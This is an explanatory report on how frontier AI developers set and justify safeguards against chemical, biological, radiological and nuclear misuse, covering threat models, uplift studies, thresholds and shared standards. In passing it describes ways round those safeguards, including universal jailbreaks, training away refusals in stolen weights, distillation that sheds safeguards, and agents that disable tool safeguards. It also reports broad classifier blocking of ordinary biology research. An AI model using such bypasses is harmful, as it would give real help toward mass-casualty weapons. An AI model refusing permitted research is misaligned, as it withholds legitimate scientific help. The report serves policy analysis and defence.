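# Voluntary standards for AI safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and the secrecy of the threat models behind them

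## Weapons misuse of AI models and the safeguards against it

Governments usually group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together as weapons of mass destruction. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have published policies for assessing whether those models could help someone make such a weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of the Claude and GPT models, now treat their leading models as able to give real help with known chemical or biological weapons, and argue that safeguards keep the resulting risk low. A safeguard is any measure that stops or detects harmful use, such as a model's refusal to answer or a check on who gets an account. No binding standard sets how strong these measures must be. Each company decides for itself, largely using reasoning it keeps private because the details could help an attacker.

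The companies try to estimate uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with the model than with the means they already had. A model can output a lot of weapons-related chemistry and still provide no uplift if the same information is available in a library. The amount of uplift possible depends on the obstacles an attacker faces, which differ a lot between chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

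### What limits an attacker

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Governments guard the existing stocks, and making more takes industrial plant that is expensive and hard to hide. The general physics has been in textbooks for decades, so a better explanation of it brings a small group hardly any closer to a bomb, though it could help a state with its own enrichment programme more. A radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, is far simpler, but the main obstacle is still getting the material. Chemical weapons require both chemical skill and ingredients that many governments control. The attacker needs these ingredients in quantity, because a chemical does not multiply after release.

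Organisms multiply, so a tiny starting amount can be enough, and much of the equipment for growing them is ordinary in legitimate laboratories. Knowledge and skill therefore make up a larger share of the difficulty in biology, and language models supply knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes rare expert talent as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. Some of that talent is tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and seldom write down.

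There is little direct evidence on whether a chatbot can make up for missing skill. A 2025 laboratory study by the organisation Active Site looked for uplift among novices but did not find it. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND later reviewed the participants' transcripts. According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was probably not the only barrier. The result is therefore less reassuring than it first looks, because newer models may give better advice, even though bench skill is slow to acquire with any model.

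*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. Eleven of the policies mention biological weapons in some form, while six cover all four classes: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The policies mainly address people who use a model as a tool. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own.

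### Two routes to misuse

An attacker can use a model through the company's app or programming interface, as ordinary users do, and try to get dangerous help despite the safeguards. Or the attacker can steal the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds, and run the model on their own hardware, where the company can't screen requests or monitor use. The stolen copy may still refuse some questions, because developers train refusals into the weights. But the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, explains that safety training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capabilities in place, so further training can undo the safety training.

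Companies therefore defend the weights separately. Eleven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include measures to protect them. The October 2024 plans on Anthropic's policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026) include requiring several people to approve any access to the weights, planting fake weights as bait for intruders, and searching the premises for surveillance devices. But in May 2025 Anthropic amended its policy so that the security standard it was about to apply no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders.

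Openly releasing a model's weights gives every user the same access as someone who stole them. Classifiers, monitoring and access rules run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover copies run elsewhere, and the developer cannot recall or repair those copies. The only safeguards that remain are the ones training left in the weights, which are gaps where the developer removed dangerous material and refusals that a determined user can train away. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a partial alternative to stealing weights, in which someone trains a second model on the outputs of a guarded one and the second model picks up some of its abilities without the safeguards.

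### The layers of safeguard

Developers layer several safeguards on models that stay on a company's servers. The Frontier Model Forum justifies this by arguing that every layer is imperfect and that the layers work best when they fail independently, so that whatever defeats one does not also defeat the next.

A user might ask an AI model, "My cultures of a dangerous human virus keep dying. What am I doing wrong?" The question could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone trying to make a weapon, and nobody could tell which from the message alone.

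The first layer of safeguards is filtering the training data. A developer can use keyword lists or a model that recognises hazardous content to remove detailed material on engineering pathogens or turning them into weapons. A model trained on the filtered data might offer the user only general advice about cell culture. But vaccine development uses the same knowledge, so a thorough filter also removes useful biology. The Forum also warns that dangerous capabilities can emerge from combinations of harmless-looking data.

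A model that could answer a dangerous question may still refuse to. Developers train models to refuse by using examples of requests they should turn down, and every member company of the Forum names this technique in its framework. Refusal rates can vary widely from one version to the next, as tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants, including one with the outer screening for biology switched off. Without that screening, earlier pre-release models had refused every request in a set asking for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The first GPT-6.2 variant refused 2.1 per cent. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with full production safeguards had blocked every request throughout,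 so testing only those variants would not have revealed the drop in refusals.

That outer layer consists of classifiers, separate models that read the request, the answer or both, and block or flag anything dangerous. In Anthropic's October 2024 plan, the classifier updates its score while the answer is still being written. In Claude Fable, the version of Anthropic's top model that anyone can use, the classifiers would probably block the question about dying cultures. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), they block most biology research tasks, and an older model, Opus 5, answers instead.

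Such broad blocking hinders ordinary scientists, and Anthropic has been reducing it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August 2026 but kept virology and toxicology off limits. Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 40 per cent fewer biology blocks in early testing than the version before it. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, meaning that it is just as hard to get dangerous help from the model despite them. A count of blocks cannot establish this, because the count falls both when a classifier wrongly blocks fewer harmless requests and when it misses more dangerous ones.

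Account monitoring is used to find suspicious patterns across messages. A question about failing cultures is unremarkable on its own but suspicious from an account that has spent weeks probing for blocked material, even if no single message would trigger a classifier. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The Forum acknowledges that it is difficult to define suspicious patterns without invading users' privacy or flagging ordinary research.

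The last layer, trusted access, gives vetted users fewer restrictions than the public, so that the safeguards don't hold back legitimate work such as vaccine research. Anthropic offers the model underlying Fable with looser safeguards under the name Claude Mythos, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical research organisations to apply for it. OpenAI's equivalent, from October 2026, is GPT-Rosalind-6. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's main model, but refused 9.4 per cent of the questions in a test of biological risk knowledge, compared with Astra's 29.2 per cent. Some of the refusals must therefore depend on how OpenAI configures the model. Applicants have to show a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use, and control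 over who in the organisation gets access. Even approved users are not allowed to request help making a biological weapon.

SecureBio sorts requests along similar lines in BioTIER, a test set of 542 prompts written by specialists. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) lists a narrow top tier that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict, a middle tier for verified researchers and a bottom tier for everyone. The example question plausibly belongs in the middle tier, where the right answer depends on who is asking. Vetting users helps with such questions, but the users Anthropic blocked in September were also scientists.

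### From the first framework to the newest ratings

A company uses its frontier safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, to decide when to put these measures in place. It starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm with an AI system, by what route, and where the system would help them. It then derives a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it says stronger safeguards are necessary, and tests its models against that threshold.

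METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 19 September of that year, was the first such framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the original pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep "risks below acceptable levels". At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish similar frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR listed twelve published policies.

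Until the spring of 2025, the chemical and biological parts of these policies were mostly promises about future models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its label for a stricter set of safeguards, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. On 17 July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced that, as a precaution, the company would treat ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a browser and run code, as "High" in biology and chemistry. High is the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating in August, and said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition.

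Anthropic's language has since become firmer. In its September 2026 system card, the company judges that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1, meaning it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. It places the model below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, "with some uncertainty". In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2 either. The blogger thezvi quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams had 16 hours to work on a scientific problem with the model, and graders estimated that reproducing their reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with the earlier Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger agrees with the decision but asks what result would have led Anthropic to the opposite one.

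OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, keeps the company's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, at High in biology and chemistry, according to passages reproduced in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The card adds that OpenAI has begun to prepare for Critical, the next level up, and is developing four scenarios to inform its threat modelling. Outside testers disagreed about how much capabilities had improved. Sequitur Research found large improvements in biology. SecureBio found mixed changes and no distinct step up, although Astra scored about 61 per cent on a virology test where the expert baseline is 21.6 per cent.

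These ratings describe what a model could do for an attacker without safeguards. Once a company accepts that the unguarded model is dangerous, the safety of a public release depends on the safeguards, and the public has to judge whether they are strong enough. The answer varies with the attacker, since a classifier that stops a novice with one account and a free evening may do little against a funded team with months to work. The threat model specifies which attackers the company has in mind and at which steps it expects the model to help them, but the public can read only an outline of it.

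The GPT-6.2 system card, which Turner (2026) quotes at length in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a version of Astra without safeguards would give them dangerous ideas in response to simple, open-ended prompts. The experts worked in a secure environment and shared no details outside the testing group. According to the card, publishing specific findings could itself draw attention to harmful insights, which is a reasonable concern. OpenAI published the experts' overall verdict that the model is weak at producing such ideas, but readers cannot check what the experts tried or what they would have counted as strong.

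## How a threat model sets a safeguard requirement

To decide how strong its safeguards must be, a company has to estimate how much harm its model would add without them and choose how much of that harm to accept. The estimate depends on the threat model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how developers build one. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and work back to the points where a model might help, or start from what a model can do and work forward to possible misuse. They get the details from expert surveys, workshops and tabletop exercises.

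### The parts of a threat model

A threat model has to specify the attacker's skill and resources, because the same AI model helps different attackers by different amounts. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a lone attacker mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting, but still struggles with the physical work. An organised group can pool skills and equipment, so it gets further with the same information. A state programme may gain less relative to its existing capabilities, but even a modest improvement could matter more because the state has specialists and laboratories to exploit it.

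The number of possible attackers also affects the requirement. It was part of Anthropic's reason for dropping sophisticated insiders from its security standard in May 2025. The company explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that its threat model involved large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, than through theft. Anthropic judged that employees added little to the total risk because few of them could steal the model.

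The attacker then has to get materials, produce the agent, turn it into a weapon and deliver it, all without attracting police attention. Failure at any step can end the attempt, so a model adds most when it helps with the step where most attempts fail. Perfect help with a step that attackers already complete nine times out of ten raises their overall chance of success by only 11 per cent, while good help with a step they complete once in a hundred tries could multiply that chance many times.

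The last part is the harm a successful attack would do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) prioritizes pathogens that could cause a pandemic, even if few people ever try to use one. The company considers chemical weapons less likely to cause a catastrophe of that size, because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks and the authorities could detect the early ones.

### Turning the parts into a number

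A simple formula combines these parts:

**added yearly harm = N × q × p × (u − 1) × (1 − s) × H**

In a year, N people attempt an attack, and a share q of them use the model. Without the model, each attacker would succeed with probability p. The model multiplies that probability by u, the uplift, and the formula subtracts 1 from u because some attackers would have succeeded anyway. Safeguards stop a share s of the attempts to get help from the model, and each successful attack kills H people.

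The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates of the real risk. Suppose that 100 people a year attempt an attack, half of them use the model, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without it, and a successful attack kills a million people. If the model makes success 1.4 times as likely, it adds 2,000 expected deaths a year without safeguards. This is an average. In almost every year nobody would die, but the model would cause about one extra successful attack every 500 years. If society tolerates 50 expected deaths a year from the model, the safeguards have to stop 97.5 per cent of attempts.

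Changing one input at a time moves the requirement a long way:

| Invented inputs | Added deaths a year without safeguards | Share of attempts the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case (u = 1.4) | 2,000 | 97.5% |
| Uplift of 2.62 | 8,100 | about 99.4% |
| 1,000 attackers | 20,000 | 99.75% |
| Baseline success of 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 75% |
| 10,000 deaths per success | 20 | none needed |

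Even if a company published every result of its safeguard tests, a reader who did not know the other inputs could not tell whether stopping 97.5 per cent of attempts was ample or far too little. A rise of 1.9 percentage points, to 99.4 per cent, would cut the number of attempts that get through by about three-quarters.

The formula also leaves out some things that a fuller threat model would include. It uses a single average for s, although the attackers who can get past safeguards may also be the ones most likely to succeed. Suppose that five skilled attackers among the 50 model users in the starting case account for 55 per cent of the expected successes. Safeguards that stop only the other 45 would stop 90 per cent of the users, so the formula would predict 200 remaining deaths when the true figure would be 1,100.

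*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents more detailed calculations of the same kind. It counts each attacker's attempts per year, and separates a higher chance of success from more attacks and from more valuable or better defended targets. In the formula above, u covers only the chance of success. If a model encouraged more people to try, N would rise as well.

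*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) treats safeguards as a delay for attackers. Experts estimate an attacker's chance of success after a given amount of work, first with no AI assistant and then with one that has no safeguards. Testers measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards, and these times are combined with the estimates to calculate how much risk the guarded assistant adds. If jailbreaking takes an attacker longer than the answers save, the attacker gains nothing, even if some of the jailbreaks work. This method is more realistic than treating safeguards as stopping a fixed share of attempts, but it requires even more inputs.

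Most of these inputs come from expert judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes first estimating the risk without AI, then asking experts how a given benchmark score would change each factor. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible risks. The spread at least shows readers how unsure the experts are, which a single figure for s would not.

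### How an assumption about time shapes the safeguards

Anthropic's February report shows how one assumption shapes the company's safeguards, though it gives no figures for the number of attackers or their chance of success. Anthropic expects a biological weapons project to take months, and a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or longer. The company therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any question in the field, especially those that don't make the model's answers worse. A jailbreak that works only briefly or lowers the quality of the answers is less useful to someone who needs months of reliable guidance.

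The company had predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most 10–20% of days. By February it knew of none that had become public in more than six months, but fixing the ones testers found privately had taken longer than it hoped.

Suppose such a jailbreak worked on a random tenth of days. Whether that would be acceptable depends on how long an attacker is assumed to need help. Someone who needed help on twenty particular days would almost never get all of it, but someone who needed one long session and could wait a month would have a 96 per cent chance of getting it. Anthropic acknowledges that a non-expert might be able to draw up a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. Its classifiers also try to block short requests, but it is less confident in its safeguards against attackers who work this way.

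### What the published thresholds require

Most companies publish capability thresholds rather than a tolerance in deaths per year. In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum explains that a numerical limit on risk would measure the right thing but is hard to apply reliably, whereas a company can test a model's capabilities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise cites a lack of reliable estimates for rare, high-impact events. But a capability threshold does not specify how much risk is acceptable, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one framework for giving no probabilities with its thresholds.

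The main thresholds for known weapons look similar at first. In the table, Anthropic's wording dates from July 2026 and the rest from May 2025.

| Threshold | Who gets help | How much help | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Significantly help" | Create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated in the threshold |
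| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful" help | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | "Significantly assist" | Become substantially more able to cause a mass-casualty event | Not stated in the threshold |
| Frontier Model Forum, shared core | People with limited scientific expertise | "Significantly enabling" | Obtain, produce or deploy biological threats | Other available resources |

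These differences could change whether a model crosses a threshold. A model that helped a novice produce an agent but not deliver it could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Anthropic's, which also requires help with deploying the agent. Google DeepMind describes the attacker by resources, while the other three describe the attacker by training, so a poor but well-trained chemist would count under Google DeepMind's wording and perhaps not under the others.

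None of the four defines how much help is "significant" or "meaningful". The Frontier Model Forum admits that developers have to use their own judgement, which makes it harder to compare companies. Amazon's threshold uses the word "material", and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) turns that word into a rule for Amazon's tests. At least one score for an attack plan must improve by a tenth of its scale or more, and the improvement must be statistically significant. Both conditions must hold when people use the model to write a plan from scratch and when they use it to improve an existing plan. The one-tenth cutoff is also a judgement, but outsiders can see it and dispute it.

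The point of comparison matters as much as the adjective. OpenAI compares its model with the tools of 2021, and in 2025 Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023. A fixed year keeps the standard constant. Meta instead asks whether a model makes something possible that existing tools, including other companies' models, do not. This measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds given the models already available. In the worked example, if a rival's unguarded model already gave attackers an uplift of 1.3, a new model at 1.4 would add only 500 expected deaths, and its safeguards would need to stop 90 per cent of attempts instead of 97.5 per cent. The danger, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", is that the total risk keeps growing as each company adds a small amount without crossing a threshold.

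Anthropic's table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons but not radiological or nuclear ones, although its 2025 thresholds covered all four. Anthropic left those two out because getting the materials is a bigger obstacle than lack of knowledge, though it is working with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks. Anthropic's reasoning fits nuclear weapons, but it is less obviously right for radiological weapons, where Amazon's tests found the clearest uplift.

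### The 2026 change to the novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic added a threshold for novel weapons in March 2025 and has rewritten it twice since. The original covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, widened this to help for any threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team backed by experts. Under that version, a model meets the threshold if it could "significantly help" such a team make and use a weapon that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

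On 26 May 2026 Anthropic replaced this wording with a version that it kept in July. Under the new version, a model has to "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that now limits the development of novel weapons. A well-resourced team could use the model to do the whole job, from designing an agent to spreading it, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic explains in footnotes that such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, that the specialists number in the hundreds, and that "otherwise" means a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

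The change loosened the threshold in one way and tightened it in another. The weapon's consequences now have to be only comparable to those of COVID-19, not far worse, but the model has to do much more. A system that doubled an expert team's chance of success would surely have counted as a significant help before, but it might not count as a substitute if the team still needed its world-leading specialist.

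Anthropic revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its changelog. If a shortage of specialists is what stops most teams, a threshold about replacing those specialists targets the right step. The new wording is also more definite, since it specifies the team, the rare experts and the year of comparison.

The weakness is that harm can rise a long way before a model replaces anyone. Suppose one team in a hundred that has a specialist would succeed, and a model raises that to two in a hundred by helping the specialist work faster. By the formula, the expected harm from those teams has doubled, whether or not they still need the specialist. "Substitute" is also hard to test, because a company would have to show that a model covers every part of a rare expert's contribution, including judgement that few people could grade. Anthropic made its decisions on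 Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 after the change, so when the blogger thezvi asked what result would have led to the opposite decision on Mythos 5.2, the question also applied to the new wording.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives an example of ambiguous evidence. A Mythos model scored above the 75th percentile of human experts in a test related to designing new biological sequences. Anthropic classed this result as an early sign, necessary but not sufficient for CB-2.

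### Evidence on uplift

The uplift u is the only input that researchers can measure by experiment without waiting for an attack. The most realistic trial so far is Active Site's laboratory study, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) and partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum and the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, 153 novices worked on five laboratory tasks that together imitate a method for making viruses from genetic material. The team preregistered its plan and randomly assigned participants to have access to language models or only to the internet. The two funders each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

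In the group with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. Each group had about 76 people, so roughly four people completed it in one and five in the other, far too few to show whether the models helped or hindered. The researchers also combined results across tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In the worked example, no safeguards would be necessary at the low end of that range, where the models reduced success, but safeguards would have to stop 99.4 per cent of attempts at the high end.

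The u in the formula refers to the whole route to a weapon, so even an exact figure for one task would not be enough to determine it. If an attacker had to get through five steps, and the model made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the attacker would be about 5.4 times as likely to succeed overall. The added harm in the example would then be about 21,900 deaths and the requirement about 99.8 per cent. But the gains may not multiply like this, because a step that people usually complete has little room to improve, and the model may not help at all with getting materials. If one step remains impossible, help with the others achieves nothing. The trial covered only laboratory work, so most of these questions remain unanswered.

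Computer-based tests show much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a factor of about 3.4. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. The exception was a long virology task, where people without a model scored 0.58 and people with one scored 0.53. The researchers suspect this was because everyone received the key scientific paper, which left little to find. This suggests that part of the uplift on other tasks came from finding information quickly, which may matter less to an attacker with months to search.

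In Anthropic's own trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reports that the internet group scored 25 per cent, people using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent (1.70 times as much) and people using Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent (2.53 times as much). The company had set 2.8 times the internet group's score as the level for stricter safeguards. Opus 4 was below that level, but its score had a margin of 13 points either way, and the top of that range is about three times the internet group's score. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4.

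Scoring 2.53 times as high does not make a plan 2.53 times as likely to work, and every plan in the Opus 4 trial contained critical failures. The trial also predates the models whose safeguards it now helps to justify. Anthropic did not repeat it for Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the February report, because it reserves this expensive test for less capable models that might not need the stricter safeguards. Skipping the test does not weaken the safeguards, but it leaves Anthropic without a comparable uplift figure for a stronger model when it needs to judge how much stronger the safeguards should become.

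The Amazon study is the largest of this group and covers all four classes of weapon. Gupta and colleagues had 527 people with limited relevant training write attack plans on paper, with either a pre-release model or only public tools, and 67 experts helped grade the plans without knowing who had used the model. The experts rated 69 per cent of the model-assisted chemical plans and 19 per cent of the biological ones at expert level. Neither class showed material uplift by Amazon's test, so expert-sounding instructions evidently do not guarantee a much better plan than people can make with a search engine.

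Only the radiological plans passed. Amazon then added training to address the problem and updated its content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the limits when retested. This finding gives some reason to question Anthropic's decision to leave radiological weapons out of its thresholds. It does not refute the company's reason, because the experts graded people's plans for getting radioactive material and nobody had to carry them out.

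The studies measure different things, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing their uplift figures directly. In the worked example, an uplift of just 1.01 is enough to reach the tolerated limit of 50 deaths, and no trial with a few hundred people could detect an improvement that small. A study that finds no significant uplift can therefore rule out a large effect, but it does not show that a model is safe to release without safeguards.

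### The case that the threat models are weak

Some researchers doubt the threat models. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the public evidence and called it immature and often speculative. An early classroom exercise that suggested a large danger did not include a comparison group that had only the internet. RAND's study of 45 people and OpenAI's study of 100 did include such a group, and both found no significant uplift. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 without giving full details of its method. The paper concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk.

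Their main objection was that information alone is not enough for an attack, which also requires laboratory skills and access to materials. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have both. They knew of no experiment that connected better information to success at the later steps. They wanted researchers to study the whole route to an attack and to pay more attention to AI tools built specifically for biology, which they considered a separate threat with its own practical limits.

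The verdict on current models is out of date because it rests on systems from 2024 and earlier. Since then, models have outperformed experts on written virology tests and helped novices with computer-based biology. The objection about the missing link has held up better. The Active Site trial, the closest yet to the experiment Peppin and colleagues wanted, found no clear difference between groups in who finished the work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* still describes biological uplift as "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific".

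Peppin and colleagues also noticed that one firm, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in three of the four studies they compared. Deloitte bought Gryphon in April 2024, and Deloitte's experts later graded Anthropic's planning trial and advised on its threat models. Few people have the expertise, and this overlap doesn't make their judgements wrong, but agreement between companies is weaker evidence when the companies consult the same small group of experts.

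Anthropic concedes much of this. In February it said that experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and that it could not easily infer from test results how much a model would help a real attacker over several months. For novel weapons, it had "not yet developed detailed threat models" of which kinds of AI help would matter most. It defends acting anyway, arguing that a rare catastrophe gives little warning and that defences against biological weapons are hard to build. This is a good argument for having safeguards while the evidence is poor, but it is less useful for deciding how strong they should be, because a poorly supported threat model can be used to justify almost any level and strict safeguards have drawbacks too. Anthropic had not extended its strongest classifiers to every use that might contribute to a novel weapon, partly because doing so could block valuable research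 in the life sciences. It was also unsure whether the benefits of any way of making that risk very low would outweigh its drawbacks for society.

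## What the shared voluntary standards ask for

Each company builds its own threat model and chooses how much risk to accept, so two companies can hold similar AI models to very different requirements. An industry body, several research groups and Anthropic have each proposed standards that every developer could follow. Most specify what a developer should report or measure, but not how good the result must be.

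### The Frontier Model Forum's safeguard documents

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the news list in the Forum's *Publications*. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit, so the companies whose safeguards it describes also help fund it. Its documents draw on discussions with experts at member companies and in the wider biosecurity community. The Forum also comments on government drafts and has an agreement for sharing information about threats.

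In its July 2025 taxonomy of biological safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum marks a technique as "consensus" when every member's safety framework explicitly mentions it. Refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers met this standard. Filtering of training data, custom-trained classifiers and account monitoring did not, because only some of the frameworks mentioned them. Consensus here means that policies the companies had already written overlapped, so no member had to change anything to reach it.

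The taxonomy sorts safeguards by whether they limit what the model knows, shape how it behaves, detect misuse and intervene, control who gets access, or help other organisations defend against attacks. It also separates changes to the model from measures in the software around it and measures in society at large, such as supply chain controls. The Forum describes a biological use and the known weaknesses for each technique. One experimental idea is to train a model on plausible but false instructions for dangerous procedures, which might ruin an attacker's work but could also mislead a legitimate researcher. The taxonomy also classed identity checks for users as experimental or proposed, but OpenAI now vets organisations before giving them GPT-Rosalind-6.

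The taxonomy leaves out ways to protect the safeguards from jailbreaks. The Forum also makes no claim about the best combination of safeguards, because measuring how well they resist new attacks is still a research problem. A developer can use the taxonomy to check whether it has overlooked a type of safeguard, but not whether its safeguards are strong enough.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), published a month earlier, covers all four classes of CBRN weapon, along with cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour. Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer applies safeguards, tests them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Testing safeguards individually shows which are weak, and testing them together can expose problems that appear only in combination. But the report sets no limit on the remaining risk. The acceptable level depends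 on how the developer offers the model and on the wider risk landscape.

One reason for this restraint is that many measures don't work for open-weight models. Another is that a fixed list could tie everyone to techniques that later prove weak. But a standard could require a result without prescribing a technique, for example that skilled testers fail to find a universal jailbreak within a set number of hours. The members would then have to agree on the number, and some might not meet it.

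The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) describes two dangers of AI agents that operate specialised biological software. An agent could let non-experts use tools that normally require training, and it could help experts develop worse threats than they could alone. Testing the agent and the tool separately might miss both dangers. The Forum warns that agents may ignore or disable a tool's built-in safeguards. It also says that monitoring has to follow an agent's actions over many steps, because the warning signs may not appear in any single exchange. It offers these points as considerations for developers and says that establishing standards still requires a coordinated effort.

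### What Anthropic recommends to the whole industry

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further by recommending a result that safeguards should achieve. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. For models at CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers at least as robust as its original ones, trusted access, and regular attempts to find jailbreaks. The policy recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights.

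Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation itself, though it gives no guarantee. For novel weapons, it recommends safeguards that even well-resourced teams would be unlikely to bypass reliably, and security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to share what it learns about the threat with policymakers, but it doesn't say it expects to meet the standard it recommends.

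The split is a retreat from Anthropic's original pledge to keep risks at acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. The company now argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. It therefore won't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

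Three of the policy's commitments depend on competitors, but they currently do little for weapons safeguards. Two of them, including both promises to delay development, apply only to models that cross Anthropic's separate threshold for automating AI research. A model could reach CB-2 without triggering either. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, the third commits Anthropic to a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to a delay. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

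Earlier versions of the policy listed specific controls for each safety level. Anthropic has stopped doing this for future models because it found the lists too rigid. An advantage of the change is that a developer has to argue why a particular attacker would fail, whereas it could satisfy a list with a poor classifier.

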